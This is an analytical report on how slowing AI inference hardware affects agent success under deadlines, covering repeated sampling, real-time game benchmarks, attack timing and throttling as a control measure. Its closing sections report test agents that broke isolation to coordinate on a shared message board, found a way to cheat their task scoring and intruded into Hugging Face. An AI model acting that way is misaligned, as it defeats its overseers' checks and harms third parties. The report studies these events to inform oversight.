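Suppose each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success and a machine can make 60 attempts before the deadline. The chance that at least one succeeds is 70%. A fivefold slowdown leaves time for only 12 attempts, which lowers that chance to 22%. Using five times as many machines, or allowing five times as long, would restore it to 70%.

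The cost of the slowdown depends on how many attempts the operator could make at full speed:

| Attempts at full speed | Success | Attempts after the slowdown | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1 | 2% |
| 60 | 70% | 12 | 22% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 60 | 70% |
| 1,500 | almost 100% | 300 | 99.8% |

An operator with far more attempts than the task needs loses almost nothing. One with only a few loses nearly four-fifths of its chance.

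This assumes that a single attempt still fits before the deadline. If one attempt already takes a machine the whole available day, a fivefold slowdown stretches it to five days. None of 60 machines would finish in time, and adding a thousand more wouldn't help.

The formula also applies to one task at a time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) assumes that attempts are independent once the task is given, with a separate p for each task. Using an average p for a set of tasks can be badly misleading. If a model has a 50% chance per attempt on one task and a 0.1% chance on another, the average is about 25%, which would suggest a 97% success rate with 12 attempts. The model would actually solve the first task almost always and the second almost never, for an average success rate of 51%.

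### What repetition achieved in 2024

Programmers had used repeated attempts before, but *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect systematically, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt.

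Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved often rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of attempts. The DeepSeek model solved 29.6% with five attempts and 56% with 250. If its success rose in a straight line on a logarithmic scale between those points, a slowed model limited to 50 attempts, a fivefold cut, would solve about 45%, which would still have beaten the best single-attempt result from any system.

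If a model has no chance of solving a task on any attempt, repeated attempts don't help, so the speed of the chip makes no difference. Brown and colleagues gave eight models from the older Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each problem in a programming contest set, and none solved any. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the same set with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. Even 10,000 failures on a problem don't prove that a model's chance of solving it is zero, but they suggest that the chance is probably below 0.03% per attempt.

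Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computation in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They trained versions of Google's PaLM 2 to revise their own answers or to judge individual steps of a solution, and tested them on school competition mathematics. Revising one answer repeatedly worked better on easier questions, where the first try was often nearly right. Fresh attempts or tree search were likely to work better on harder questions, because the model had to find a different approach. Choosing the method by difficulty matched best-of-n with about a quarter of the computation, but no method helped much on the hardest questions.

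A fourfold saving in computation would offset most of a fivefold slowdown for an operator who had been using plain best-of-n. But revisions have to run one after another, so on a slow chip a chain of 16 revisions could take longer than 64 attempts spread over many machines.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody could tell which one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased pass@k from 82.9% to 98.4%. When majority voting or a model trained to score answers was used to choose the final answer, the largest improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A user relying on either method would therefore lose almost no accuracy if limited to 2,000 attempts instead of 10,000.

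Repeated sampling loses much of its benefit even when the checker choosing among the attempts is fairly reliable. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested a model of about a billion parameters on 512 school word problems, with 32 attempts at each. A single attempt was right 20.9% of the time. A perfect checker raised this to 77.2%, while a checker that was wrong 10% of the time raised it to 53.1%. A checker that was wrong half the time did no better than picking an attempt at random. Majority voting reached 45.5%.

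The earlier example shows why false approvals do so much harm. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, and the operator picks at random among the accepted answers. Each attempt passes the check with probability

s = p + f(1 − p)

and the chance of ending up with a right answer after k attempts is

(p ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

With p at 2% and f at 5%, 60 attempts succeed 29% of the time, compared with 70% for a perfect checker. Twelve attempts succeed 17% of the time. The slowdown therefore lowers the success rate by 12 percentage points instead of 48, because most of the extra answers that pass the checker are wrong.

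Search agents, which look up information over many steps, show the same pattern. In *TRACE* (2026), at least one of 16 attempts was right for 90.9% of questions, but majority voting found the right answer for only 75.5% and a trained selector for 78.6%. With four attempts, the figures were 80.1%, 69.7% and 71.5%. Cutting the number of attempts fourfold therefore reduced pass@k by 11 points, but reduced the accuracy available to a user by only 6 or 7.

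Software and formal proofs are easier to check, but tests can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues examined 122 programming contest problems and found that 35 had tests that rejected at least one correct solution. Trained checkers can also give high scores to wrong answers, and Snell and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling easily exploited this weakness in one of theirs.

An attacker trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether an attempt worked, so pass@k is a fair measure of the attacker's chances. A slowdown that leaves time for fewer attempts before a deadline meaningfully lowers those chances.

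### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same number of tokens in total. For each benchmark, the table gives the share of tasks solved at the largest budget and the total budget at which ten runs overtook one.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs overtake one at |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
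| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

These are pass@k scores, so they assume that someone can recognise a correct run. For HealthBench, which awards partial marks, McFadyen and colleagues counted any answer above the median score as correct.

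Splitting the budget helped most on question-and-answer tests, where each attempt is short. An operator with ten machines can run the ten attempts in parallel, in roughly a tenth of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten machines, each running at a fifth of full speed, would finish in about half the time that one full-speed machine needs for its long run, and would solve 19 percentage points more of the questions.

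Command-line work, research mathematics and software repair need longer individual runs. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs scored only about 3 points higher than one, and only near the largest budget. With a single machine and a fixed deadline, a fivefold slowdown would cut the FrontierMath budget from 10 million tokens to 2 million. That is well below the budget at which ten runs start to beat one, so the operator would do better to use all 2 million tokens on a single run.

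The gain from splitting was generally smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. Newer models apparently get more out of a long run, so slow chips affect them more, because extra machines cannot easily make up the lost time. The evidence for this trend is thin, though, because it comes from six models and only 12 FrontierMath problems.

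*Frontier-Eng* (2026), which tests agents on engineering problems, also found that depth matters, but less than one might expect. Its agents had 256 steps to improve a design, either in one chain or divided among several. Relative to the best result, the scores were:

| Chains | Steps in each | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.91 |

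Eight machines, each slowed fivefold, could run the eight chains in the time a full-speed machine takes to run 160 steps. They would finish before one full-speed machine could run all 256 steps in sequence, and the score would be only 3% lower.

Longer runs can also stop improving results. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including writing fast chip programs, proving theorems and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. On one machine-learning problem, the average score was 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents working for 6 hours did better than one working for 12.

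With about 100 independent agents to choose from, the best result was not much better than with 20, which already achieved 60–94% of the gain. Wang, Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

expected best of N attempts = μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is the expected highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It rises slowly, from 1.87 for 20 draws to 2.51 for 100. In the browser task, which scores progress from 0 to 16, single agents averaged 3.75 with a standard deviation of 0.75. By this formula, the best of 100 agents would score about 5.6 and the best of 20 about 5.2.

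Agents working in teams can outperform five times as many working alone. When Wang, Chen and colleagues put agents in teams of ten that shared notes on a forum, the teams averaged 5.40 on the browser task, with a standard deviation of 0.92. The same formula gives about 5.9 for the better of two teams (20 agents), more than for the best of 100 agents working alone. Averaged over the 12 tasks, ten teams of ten scored 27% higher than 100 separate agents.

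The researchers also ran OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Its scores were high and varied little between runs, so further runs added little, much as McFadyen and colleagues found for newer models. Doing fewer runs has little effect on such a model's results, but a delay to each run is harder to compensate for.

Splitting one run across several chips is a poor way to make up for slow hardware. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2025) found that using four chips instead of one sped up a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model only 1.7 times and slowed down a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Running separate attempts on the four chips would have produced about four times as many attempts as one chip.

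### Many attempts on one chip

An operator doesn't always need more machines to make more attempts, because one chip can run several as a batch when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter model could make 16 attempts in almost the same time as one. On competition mathematics, voting among parallel attempts matched the accuracy of longer reasoning and was 1.6 times faster, but used about nine times as many tokens.

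A slowdown that comes from memory bandwidth alone is therefore easier to offset, because it leaves room for a batch about five times as large. In the earlier example, an operator who was not already running full batches could make 60 attempts before the deadline instead of 12 on the same machine. The operator would need enough memory for the extra conversations, and each attempt would still have to be short enough to finish in time. This would not work if the throttle slowed arithmetic as much as memory bandwidth.

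Wang, Zhang and colleagues combined parallel attempts with speculative decoding. With 16 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 85.9% accuracy in 96 seconds. A single attempt without speculative decoding took 420 seconds to reach 85.4%. An operator who had used neither method would make up for nearly all of a fivefold slowdown by adopting both.

Dropping weak attempts early saves more time. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) describes a method that uses the model's internal activity to judge each attempt in progress and stops the unpromising ones. On one set of competition problems, it reached 70% accuracy in about 40% of the time ordinary voting took to reach 65%.

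Parallel attempts add little time only while the texts are short. The model that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used has 64 gigabytes of weights, and each attempt adds about a quarter of a gigabyte of key-value cache per thousand tokens. At a thousand tokens, 16 attempts need only about 6% more reading from memory than one. At 100,000 tokens, each attempt would have about 24 gigabytes of cache, and 16 would need about five times as much reading as one. Sadhukhan and colleagues note that attempts can share the cache for the prompt, but not for the text that each writes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested answers of up to 8,192 tokens. They also note that large servers handling hundreds of requests at once have little spare arithmetic capacity. An agent several hours into a task, or one on a busy commercial service, would therefore gain much less from parallel attempts.

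### Thinking time in board games

Game programs have traded time for strength for much longer than language models have. A chess engine searches a tree of possible moves and replies, and with more time it can search deeper. Programmers measure the effect by having an engine play against a copy of itself with a different time limit, then converting the results into Elo ratings. A player rated D points below its opponent can expect a score of

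1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D ÷ 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

By a common rule of thumb, doubling a chess engine's thinking time adds 50 to 70 points to its rating, with smaller gains at very long time limits. A fivefold slowdown is equivalent to halving the thinking time about 2.3 times, so it would lower the rating by 116 to 163 points. Against an equally good opponent that kept its full speed, the engine's expected score would fall from 50% to between 28% and 34%. Given five times as long for each move, it would play as well as before.

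Better judgement can outweigh a large disadvantage in speed. In matches that DeepMind published in 2018, its program AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, with a tenth of the thinking time. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, but AlphaZero's neural network was better at choosing which positions to examine.

In a 2021 study of the board game Hex, which Brown and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their own work, Jones found that playing strength rose predictably with the computation spent on tree search. Ten times more training could replace about 15 times more search, so roughly four times more training would make up for a fivefold slowdown.

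The smooth gain from each doubling resembles the token-budget curves for language models, but the ratings cannot be applied to those models. A game has fixed rules, so a program can simulate millions of moves and identify winning final positions with certainty. An agent working on a real computer network often has to carry out an action to learn what it does, and some actions cannot be undone. Elo ratings also measure strength relative to an opponent. If both engines slow down fivefold, neither gains much of an advantage. A model searching a fixed program for flaws has an opponent only if someone is trying to find and repair the same flaws first.

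## Games that do not pause: agents tested against a running clock

A chess position stays the same while a player thinks, but in an action game the enemies keep moving. Several research groups have tested language models on games and simulations that keep running, then compared the scores with those the same models get when everything pauses for each answer. The difference shows how much the time spent thinking lowers the score, so these experiments come close to a direct test of slower hardware.

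### A slower model and a faster world

Researchers can study a slowed model without slowing any chips, by speeding up a game that never pauses. The model's deadline is the game's next step, so running the game five times faster leaves the model a fifth as many tokens per step, just as a chip five times slower would.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, use tokens as the clock. Their games advance one step each time the model has had time to generate a set number of tokens. On DeepSeek's commercial service, running time rose almost exactly in line with the token count, at 0.047 seconds per token. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, convert thinking time into game time instead:

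frames missed = thinking time × frames per second

The simulator runs at 30 frames a second, so a model that thinks for 4 seconds misses 120 frames. On a chip a fifth as fast, it would miss 600.

Speeding up the game is equivalent to slowing the chip only if the model's computation is the only delay. Suppose an answer takes 0.5 seconds, of which 0.2 is network delay. On a chip five times slower, it would take 1.7 seconds, because the network delay stays the same. If the game ran five times faster instead, it would change as much during the answer as it previously did in 2.5 seconds. Speeding up the game therefore overstates the effect of slower chips on models that people reach over the internet.

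### The same games, paused and live

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, built RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six types of game. Models read a text description of the game and choose from a list of legal moves. While a model thinks, the game continues with the model's previous command, so Mario may run into an enemy before the command to jump arrives. Scores from 0 to 100 measure progress towards a target, such as eating 85 pieces of food in Snake.

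Pan and colleagues compared two models on ten test tasks per game type. GPT-6.1-sol reasons at length and took about 19 seconds per response. Jev picks from a fixed set of options and took about half a second. When the games paused for each answer, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types and averaged 43.9 to Jev's 28.3. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51.

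They also ran the games at 1.5 and 2 times the normal speed. Jev's scores were:

| Game | Paused | Live | 1.5× speed | 2× speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 29.3 | 21.8 | 19.1 | 17.4 |
| Snake | 39.7 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Tetris | 26.7 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Temple (obstacle course) | 25.7 | 10.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 41.6 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| Bird (flying through gaps) | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
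| Average | 28.3 | 13.5 | 10.9 | 6.6 |

All the columns measure capability, but only the paused scores measure it without a time limit. Doubling the speed of the live games, which is equivalent to halving the model's speed, halved Jev's average. If each further doubling halved it again, a fivefold slowdown would reduce the average to about 2.6, not far above GPT-6.1-sol's live score.

A short delay is enough to ruin a game of Snake. At normal speed, the snake moves every 0.67 seconds and Jev's median response takes 0.33 seconds. At double speed, the snake moves about as often as Jev answers, and the score is close to zero. Speed made little difference in Bird until the game ran twice as fast. In that game, the model chooses a schedule of wing flaps, which continues while it thinks about the next one. Pan and colleagues suggest that this planning ahead may explain the result, but they did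 not test this separately.

GPT-6.1-sol reasons for too long to play these games live. Its live score is already near zero, so slower chips would hardly affect it. Chips five times faster would not help it much in Snake either. Even if they cut its average response to 3.8 seconds, the snake would still make more than five moves before each answer.

Speed alone isn't enough to score well on RealtimeBench. Open-Jev-2B answered in 0.41 seconds but averaged only 1.7, while the best live score, 16.6, came from a model that took 0.82 seconds. Because all the scores are low, the benchmark mostly shows how delay affects poor players. A model that played well might have more room for error, or it might depend more on precise timing.

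### How much thinking fits into a step

Wen and colleagues varied the time pressure over a wider range, in three games: crossing a busy road, Snake, and cooking alongside a scripted partner. They tested three kinds of agent. The planner, DeepSeek-R1, reasons at length and then carries out several moves. The quick responder, DeepSeek-V3, chooses one move at a time. The third, AgileThinker, runs both models at once, so R1 keeps planning in the background while V3 picks each move after reading what R1 has written so far.

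The table gives average scores at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best result that any agent achieved.

| Tokens per step | Planner | Quick responder | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

A fivefold slowdown would cut the number of tokens available per step from 32,000 to 6,400. Interpolating between the rows suggests that the planner's score would fall from 0.92 to about 0.09 and the combined agent's from 0.90 to about 0.7. The quick responder would be unaffected because its answers fit within 4,000 tokens.

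In the cooking game, halving the tokens per step from 16,000 to 8,000 cut the planner's score from 1.00 to 0.09. On AISI's cyberattack tasks, each fivefold cut in the token budget lowered success by a similar number of percentage points. Those tasks mostly stayed the same while the agent worked, whereas in a moving game a late plan may suit a situation that no longer exists. In one Snake game, R1 planned its moves from an earlier position and steered the snake into a wall.

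Stopping R1 early did not solve the problem. When Wen and colleagues cut off its reasoning at 4,000 tokens, it scored 0.01 because it usually had not yet chosen a move. The combined agent's average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.72 when its two models had to share a limited throughput at 8,000 tokens per step, so its advantage doesn't come mainly from running two models at once.

These games are slow by human standards. At 0.047 seconds per token, a step of 8,000 tokens lasts over six minutes, and one of 32,000 lasts about 25 minutes. Delay can therefore ruin a plan even when events unfold over many minutes, if the model takes longer than that to think.

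### Nearly the same model at two speeds

Jev and GPT-6.1-sol differ in both speed and ability, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of speed. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, where they ran Qwen2.5 models with weights stored in either 16 or 8 bits. The 8-bit versions are faster and lose little quality, so most of the difference in results should come from speed.

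In a simulated stock market, the 14-billion-parameter model made a daily profit of 23.1% when it took 0.8 seconds per decision and 17.2% when it took 1.3 seconds. Taking about 1.6 times as long reduced its profit by a quarter. This result is partly due to the simulation's design, which gives the fastest trader the best price and worsens the price steadily with delay. The test also covered only two companies' shares on a single day.

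A smaller model would have been a poor way to make up for slow hardware. The 7-billion-parameter model took 0.6 seconds per decision but lost 3.3%. Its 8-bit version took 0.4 seconds and lost 12.9%, a loss Kang and colleagues attribute to making poor decisions faster.

Speed mattered more in the fighting game Street Fighter. The 8-bit version of a 3-billion-parameter model took 222 milliseconds per move and won 72.5% of its matches against the 16-bit version, which took 349 milliseconds. But each move in the game takes about 200 milliseconds to play out, so answering faster than that brings no benefit. A model that could answer in 40 milliseconds could therefore be slowed fivefold without playing worse.

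In a contest, it also matters whether the opponents slow down. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, tested language models in a shooting game that either paused for each answer or advanced every 250 or 40 milliseconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 3.2 seconds per answer. When it had to cooperate with copies of itself to collect coins under fire from automatic turrets, its score fell from 0.78 in the paused game to 0.13 at 250 milliseconds and 0.04 at 40. Against other language models, it fell only from 0.82 to 0.68 and then 0.54. Those opponents were also delayed, and some of the weakest scored slightly higher because the strong models had become less dangerous. Slowing one player would presumably lower its score more than slowing everyone.

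### Deadlines in everyday tasks

The same pattern appears in tasks closer to ordinary work. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta, 2026) gave agents errands on a simulated smartphone. In one, the agent has to message several colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. On the time-sensitive errands, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting succeeded 34.4% of the time when its thinking took no simulated time, and 0% when that time counted. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate fell from 26.7% to 8.1%.

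Raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its success rate on errands that involved a long series of actions from 31.9% to 69.2%, but reduced its success rate on time-sensitive errands from 5.2% to zero.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, studied decisions that stay in force until a new one replaces them. In one example, call-centre software has to stop recording while a customer reads out card details. If the situation calls for K decisions over H seconds, and a model that is always right delivers each one L seconds late, then

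share of time with the right decision in force = 1 − K × L ÷ H

This holds as long as L is shorter than the time between changes.

Lin and Wang recorded each model's answers once and replayed them with events arriving at different rates, so only the model's speed relative to the world changed. GPT-6 Astra took about 2.35 seconds per answer and was right 99.9% of the time when delay didn't count. At the slowest pace, the right decision changed about every 21 seconds, and Astra had the right one in place 87.5% of the time, close to the 89% that the formula predicts. A fivefold slowdown would make each decision almost 12 seconds late, so Astra would have the right one in place only about half the time. At faster paces Astra did much worse even without a slowdown, and its average across all paces was 49.5%.

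Zheng and colleagues simulated robots rescuing objects from fire, flood and wind. In the fire, GPT-5 saved 73% of the objects' value when the simulation paused while it thought, and 35% when the simulation kept running. Across all three hazards, GPT-5 thought for about 4 seconds before each action, which took up two-thirds of its time, and completed nine actions on average. A fivefold slowdown would lengthen the thinking to 20 seconds but not the walking and lifting, so GPT-5 would complete only two or three actions. GPT-3.5, a much older model, did worse than GPT-5 when the simulation paused but slightly better when it kept running, because it thought for only 2.5 seconds.

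### Thinking before the clock starts

A slow model can still help if it does its thinking in advance. Since GPT-6.1-sol was too slow to play the live games well, Pan and colleagues used it to teach Jev. It studied recordings of Jev's failures and tried other moves from saved moments in practice games while the game was paused. It then wrote short instructions and revised them based on how Jev did with them in live practice. Pan and colleagues adopted a new set of instructions only if it raised Jev's score on separate tasks.

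The instructions are simple rules that apply to many situations, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again in Mario, or keeping an escape route open in Snake instead of chasing food into a dead end. After two rounds of teaching, Jev's average in live test games rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. Jev played those games without GPT-6.1-sol.

Practice was essential, because the teacher's instructions didn't improve Jev's average when it only studied recordings of failures. The finished instructions also helped three other models. One of them, StartLux 4B, raised its average from 12.2 to 25.1, although most of that gain came from the obstacle course.

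The teacher could write the same instructions on chips five times slower, but it would take longer, and Jev would react more slowly during the game. Pan and colleagues did not test the taught version of Jev at faster game speeds, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain if both models ran more slowly.

Planning ahead can have a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues had a language model choose several objects to rescue, in order, instead of asking it again after each one. This cut the average wait before an action to 0.4 seconds and raised the share of value saved to 40%, compared with 25% for the best model that decided step by step. Adding a second model that checked the plan in the background raised the share to 44%.

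The stored thinking can also take the form of an ordinary computer program, which needs no AI chip to run, so throttling AI chips would not slow it. Wen and colleagues asked R1 to write programs that would play their games. With 4,000 tokens per step, the programs scored 0.25 on average, compared with 0.05 when R1 planned the moves itself. They did best in the road-crossing game, where a simple search finds a safe path, and poorly in Snake. In the cooperative shooting game, a simple program that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand scored 0.34 even at the fastest setting, where Gemini scored 0.04.

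*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a model keeps reasoning in the background while it plays scenarios from the shooting game Doom. The system reacted much faster than an agent that used the same model but finished thinking before each action, and it kept the benefits of reasoning.

Slower hardware therefore delays preparation, but it can make a model react too late to succeed. Someone who knows what is coming can spend five days preparing instead of one, then rely on a fast model or a program. Slow chips limit a model more when it has to work out a response to something new while events continue. Real attackers and defenders do some preparing and some reacting.

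Preparation also requires conditions that a real opponent may not allow. GPT-6.1-sol could return to a saved position and try again, and Pan and colleagues tested its instructions only on the types of game it had practised. Plans can also go out of date. Zheng and colleagues' agent measures how far its surroundings have changed since it made a plan, and discards the plan if they have changed too much. It then has to wait for the language model again, which takes longer on a slower chip.

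## Cyberattacks and other harms: which tasks have deadlines

A game's designer sets its time limit, but in other settings the time available depends on the task. Slower inference delays someone studying a copy of a program on a private machine, who can take as long as they like. It may stop an intruder in a live network from succeeding, because the intruder has only until the owner finds and removes them.

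### A timing model

An agent's job takes M hours of model time, when the chip is reading or writing tokens, and E hours of everything else, such as running commands, loading websites or waiting for people to reply. Slower inference lengthens only M. If the steps follow one another and the deadline is D hours away, an agent slowed by a factor of s succeeds only if

sM + E ≤ D

Rearranging gives the largest slowdown that the job can absorb:

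largest slowdown = (D − E) ÷ M

The table compares two jobs with a deadline of eight hours.

| Model time | Other time | Total at full speed | Total after a fivefold slowdown | Largest slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours | 3 |
| 0.5 hours | 4 hours | 4.5 hours | 6.5 hours | 8 |

At full speed, both jobs finish hours before their deadlines. With a fivefold slowdown, the first finishes four hours late, but the second still finishes on time.

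If the model runs s times slower and model time makes up a share u of the original run, the slowed run takes 1 + (s − 1)u times as long. In the robot rescues that Zheng and colleagues simulated, thinking took up about two-thirds of GPT-5's time, so a fivefold slowdown would make the run about 3.7 times as long. If the share were a tenth, the run would take only 1.4 times as long.

Two models can spend different shares of the same job on inference. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested agents on hacking-contest challenges. GPT-5.5 used its tools about 21 times per attempt, while DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheaper model, used them about 145 times. If each use took ten seconds, GPT-5.5 would wait about three and a half minutes per attempt and DeepSeek would wait about 24 minutes. Slower inference chips wouldn't lengthen either wait. Kassianik and colleagues recorded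 costs rather than time, so their results don't show how much of each run was spent on inference.

### Sorting harms by their deadlines

Much dangerous work has no deadline. An attacker can look for flaws in a copy of a program, plan an operation or design a tool in private, so nobody knows to respond. A project with 40 hours of model time and 5 hours of other work takes 45 hours at full speed and 205 hours (about eight and a half days) when the model runs at a fifth of that speed, but the attacker ends up with the same flaw, plan or tool. A slowdown does limit how many such projects one machine can complete in a year, which matters more for someone running hundreds of them than for someone who needs one.

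Other tasks must be finished before someone responds. Once a software maker publishes a fix, attackers must exploit the flaw before their targets install it. An intruder must finish before the victim notices and shuts them out. Slower inference can make a model fail at these tasks because it generates fewer tokens in the available time. AISI's token-budget curves give an idea of how much this lowers the chance of success.

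In a third group of tasks, most of the time is spent waiting for something other than the model. In laboratory work, cells take days to grow and suppliers take weeks to deliver. Suppose a 90-day project includes 20 hours of model time. A fivefold slowdown adds 80 hours, which lengthens the project by less than 4%. Email fraud is similar, because the victim may take a day to reply and will not notice whether the next message took one minute to write or five.

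Some cases don't fit neatly into one group. An attacker hunting for an unknown flaw sees no deadline, but somebody else may find and fix the same flaw first. The wait for that is unpredictable, so a half-life describes it better than a fixed D. If half of such flaws remain open after h days, and the attacker needs T days, then

chance that the flaw is still open = 2^(−T ÷ h)

Suppose the attacker needs two days at full speed and ten after the slowdown:

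| Half-life of the opportunity | Still open after 2 days | Still open after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 99% | 93% |
| 7 days | 82% | 37% |
| 1 day | 25% | 0.1% |

The search is almost the same as private work with no deadline when the half-life is 100 days, but when it is one day, the search becomes a race that the slowed attacker nearly always loses.

The formula also applies to a published flaw that many organisations have to patch. If half of the remaining vulnerable servers receive the fix each week, an attacker who is ready after two days finds 82% of them still open, and one who needs ten days finds 37%. Because some servers are still open, a criminal looking for any victim loses less from the delay than a spy who needs to get into one particular organisation.

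Fraud can also change groups partway through. A swindler who moves from email to a live phone call has to answer within a second or two. If the model normally takes one second to start replying, a fivefold slowdown makes the victim wait five seconds, which may make them suspicious. The slower model could still write a script before the call, as GPT-6.1-sol prepared instructions for a faster model in Pan and colleagues' games.

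Sorting by deadline therefore works better for the stages of an attack than for whole attacks. A group might spend months choosing a target and developing tools, then have only a few hours between its first visible action and the victim's response. A slowdown delays the early stages and can make the last one fail. The attackers can reduce that risk by having the model do more of its work before they become visible, if they can predict what they will find.

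### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI invited in, reconstructs the timeline in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but on the evening of July 8, one agent set up a message board that others could reach. Over the following days, about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

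About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. Many of their runs ended early on July 12, and the activity then wound down.

The first message came about 80 hours before many of the runs ended. If everything had run five times slower, the agents would have completed only the first 16 hours' worth of that work. By that point at full speed, they had already found a general way to cheat on their tasks. A summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, dates this to within the first four hours. About ten hours after the first message, another agent joined that later directed hundreds of others. But the attack on Hugging Face was still more than a day away, so a fivefold slowdown might have prevented it.

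This estimate assumes that the runs would still have ended on July 12. METR does not know why so many stopped then, but agents in two batches with different start times stopped together, which suggests a fixed end time rather than a token limit. If OpenAI had used slower chips, it might well have allowed more time for the tests, and the agents could have reached the same point about 12 days after the first message instead of two and a half. The real delay would have been shorter, because commands and other waits would not have taken longer.

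The attack on Hugging Face had a different time limit, which was how long the company took to notice the intruders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend. The company later reported in a technical timeline that the intruders were inside for roughly two and a half days. It recovered about 17,600 of their actions from July 9 to 13, an average of one every 22 seconds across all the agents.

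### How much time a slowdown buys

Ma and Forzani argue that throttling a suspect model "buys time for investigation". Whether the extra time changes the outcome depends on when the throttle starts and how long the investigation takes. Suppose an attack still needs m hours of model time and e hours of other time when the operator applies the throttle, and investigators need I hours to recognise and stop it. The throttle makes the difference only if

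m + e < I < sm + e

If the attack has four hours of model time left and two hours that don't depend on the model's speed, it would finish in 6 hours at full speed and in 22 hours after a fivefold slowdown. Investigators who need ten hours would therefore be in time only if the model were slowed. The slowdown wouldn't change the outcome for investigators who need three hours, who would be in time anyway, or for a team that returns from a weekend 60 hours later, which would be too late in both cases.

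Extra time is also useless if nobody notices anything wrong. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, engineers let AI agents probe a staging copy of the institute's research platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced monitoring system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials.

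Slowing an intruder can also delay its detection. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion when an AI system that sorts security alerts connected several suspicious signals from the intruders' actions. If each action has a fixed chance d of triggering an alert, the chance of remaining unnoticed after n actions is (1 − d)^n, whether the actions take a day or a week. A slower intruder would therefore get just as far before the first alert. But a review at fixed times, such as a weekly audit, would catch a slower intruder at an earlier stage of the attack.

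Slower inference helps most clearly between the alert and the response. After the incident, Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. If that person then needed half an hour to shut the intruders out, agents acting every 22 seconds would complete about 82 more actions. Agents with inference five times slower would complete about 16, or somewhat more if part of each 22-second interval was spent waiting rather than on inference.

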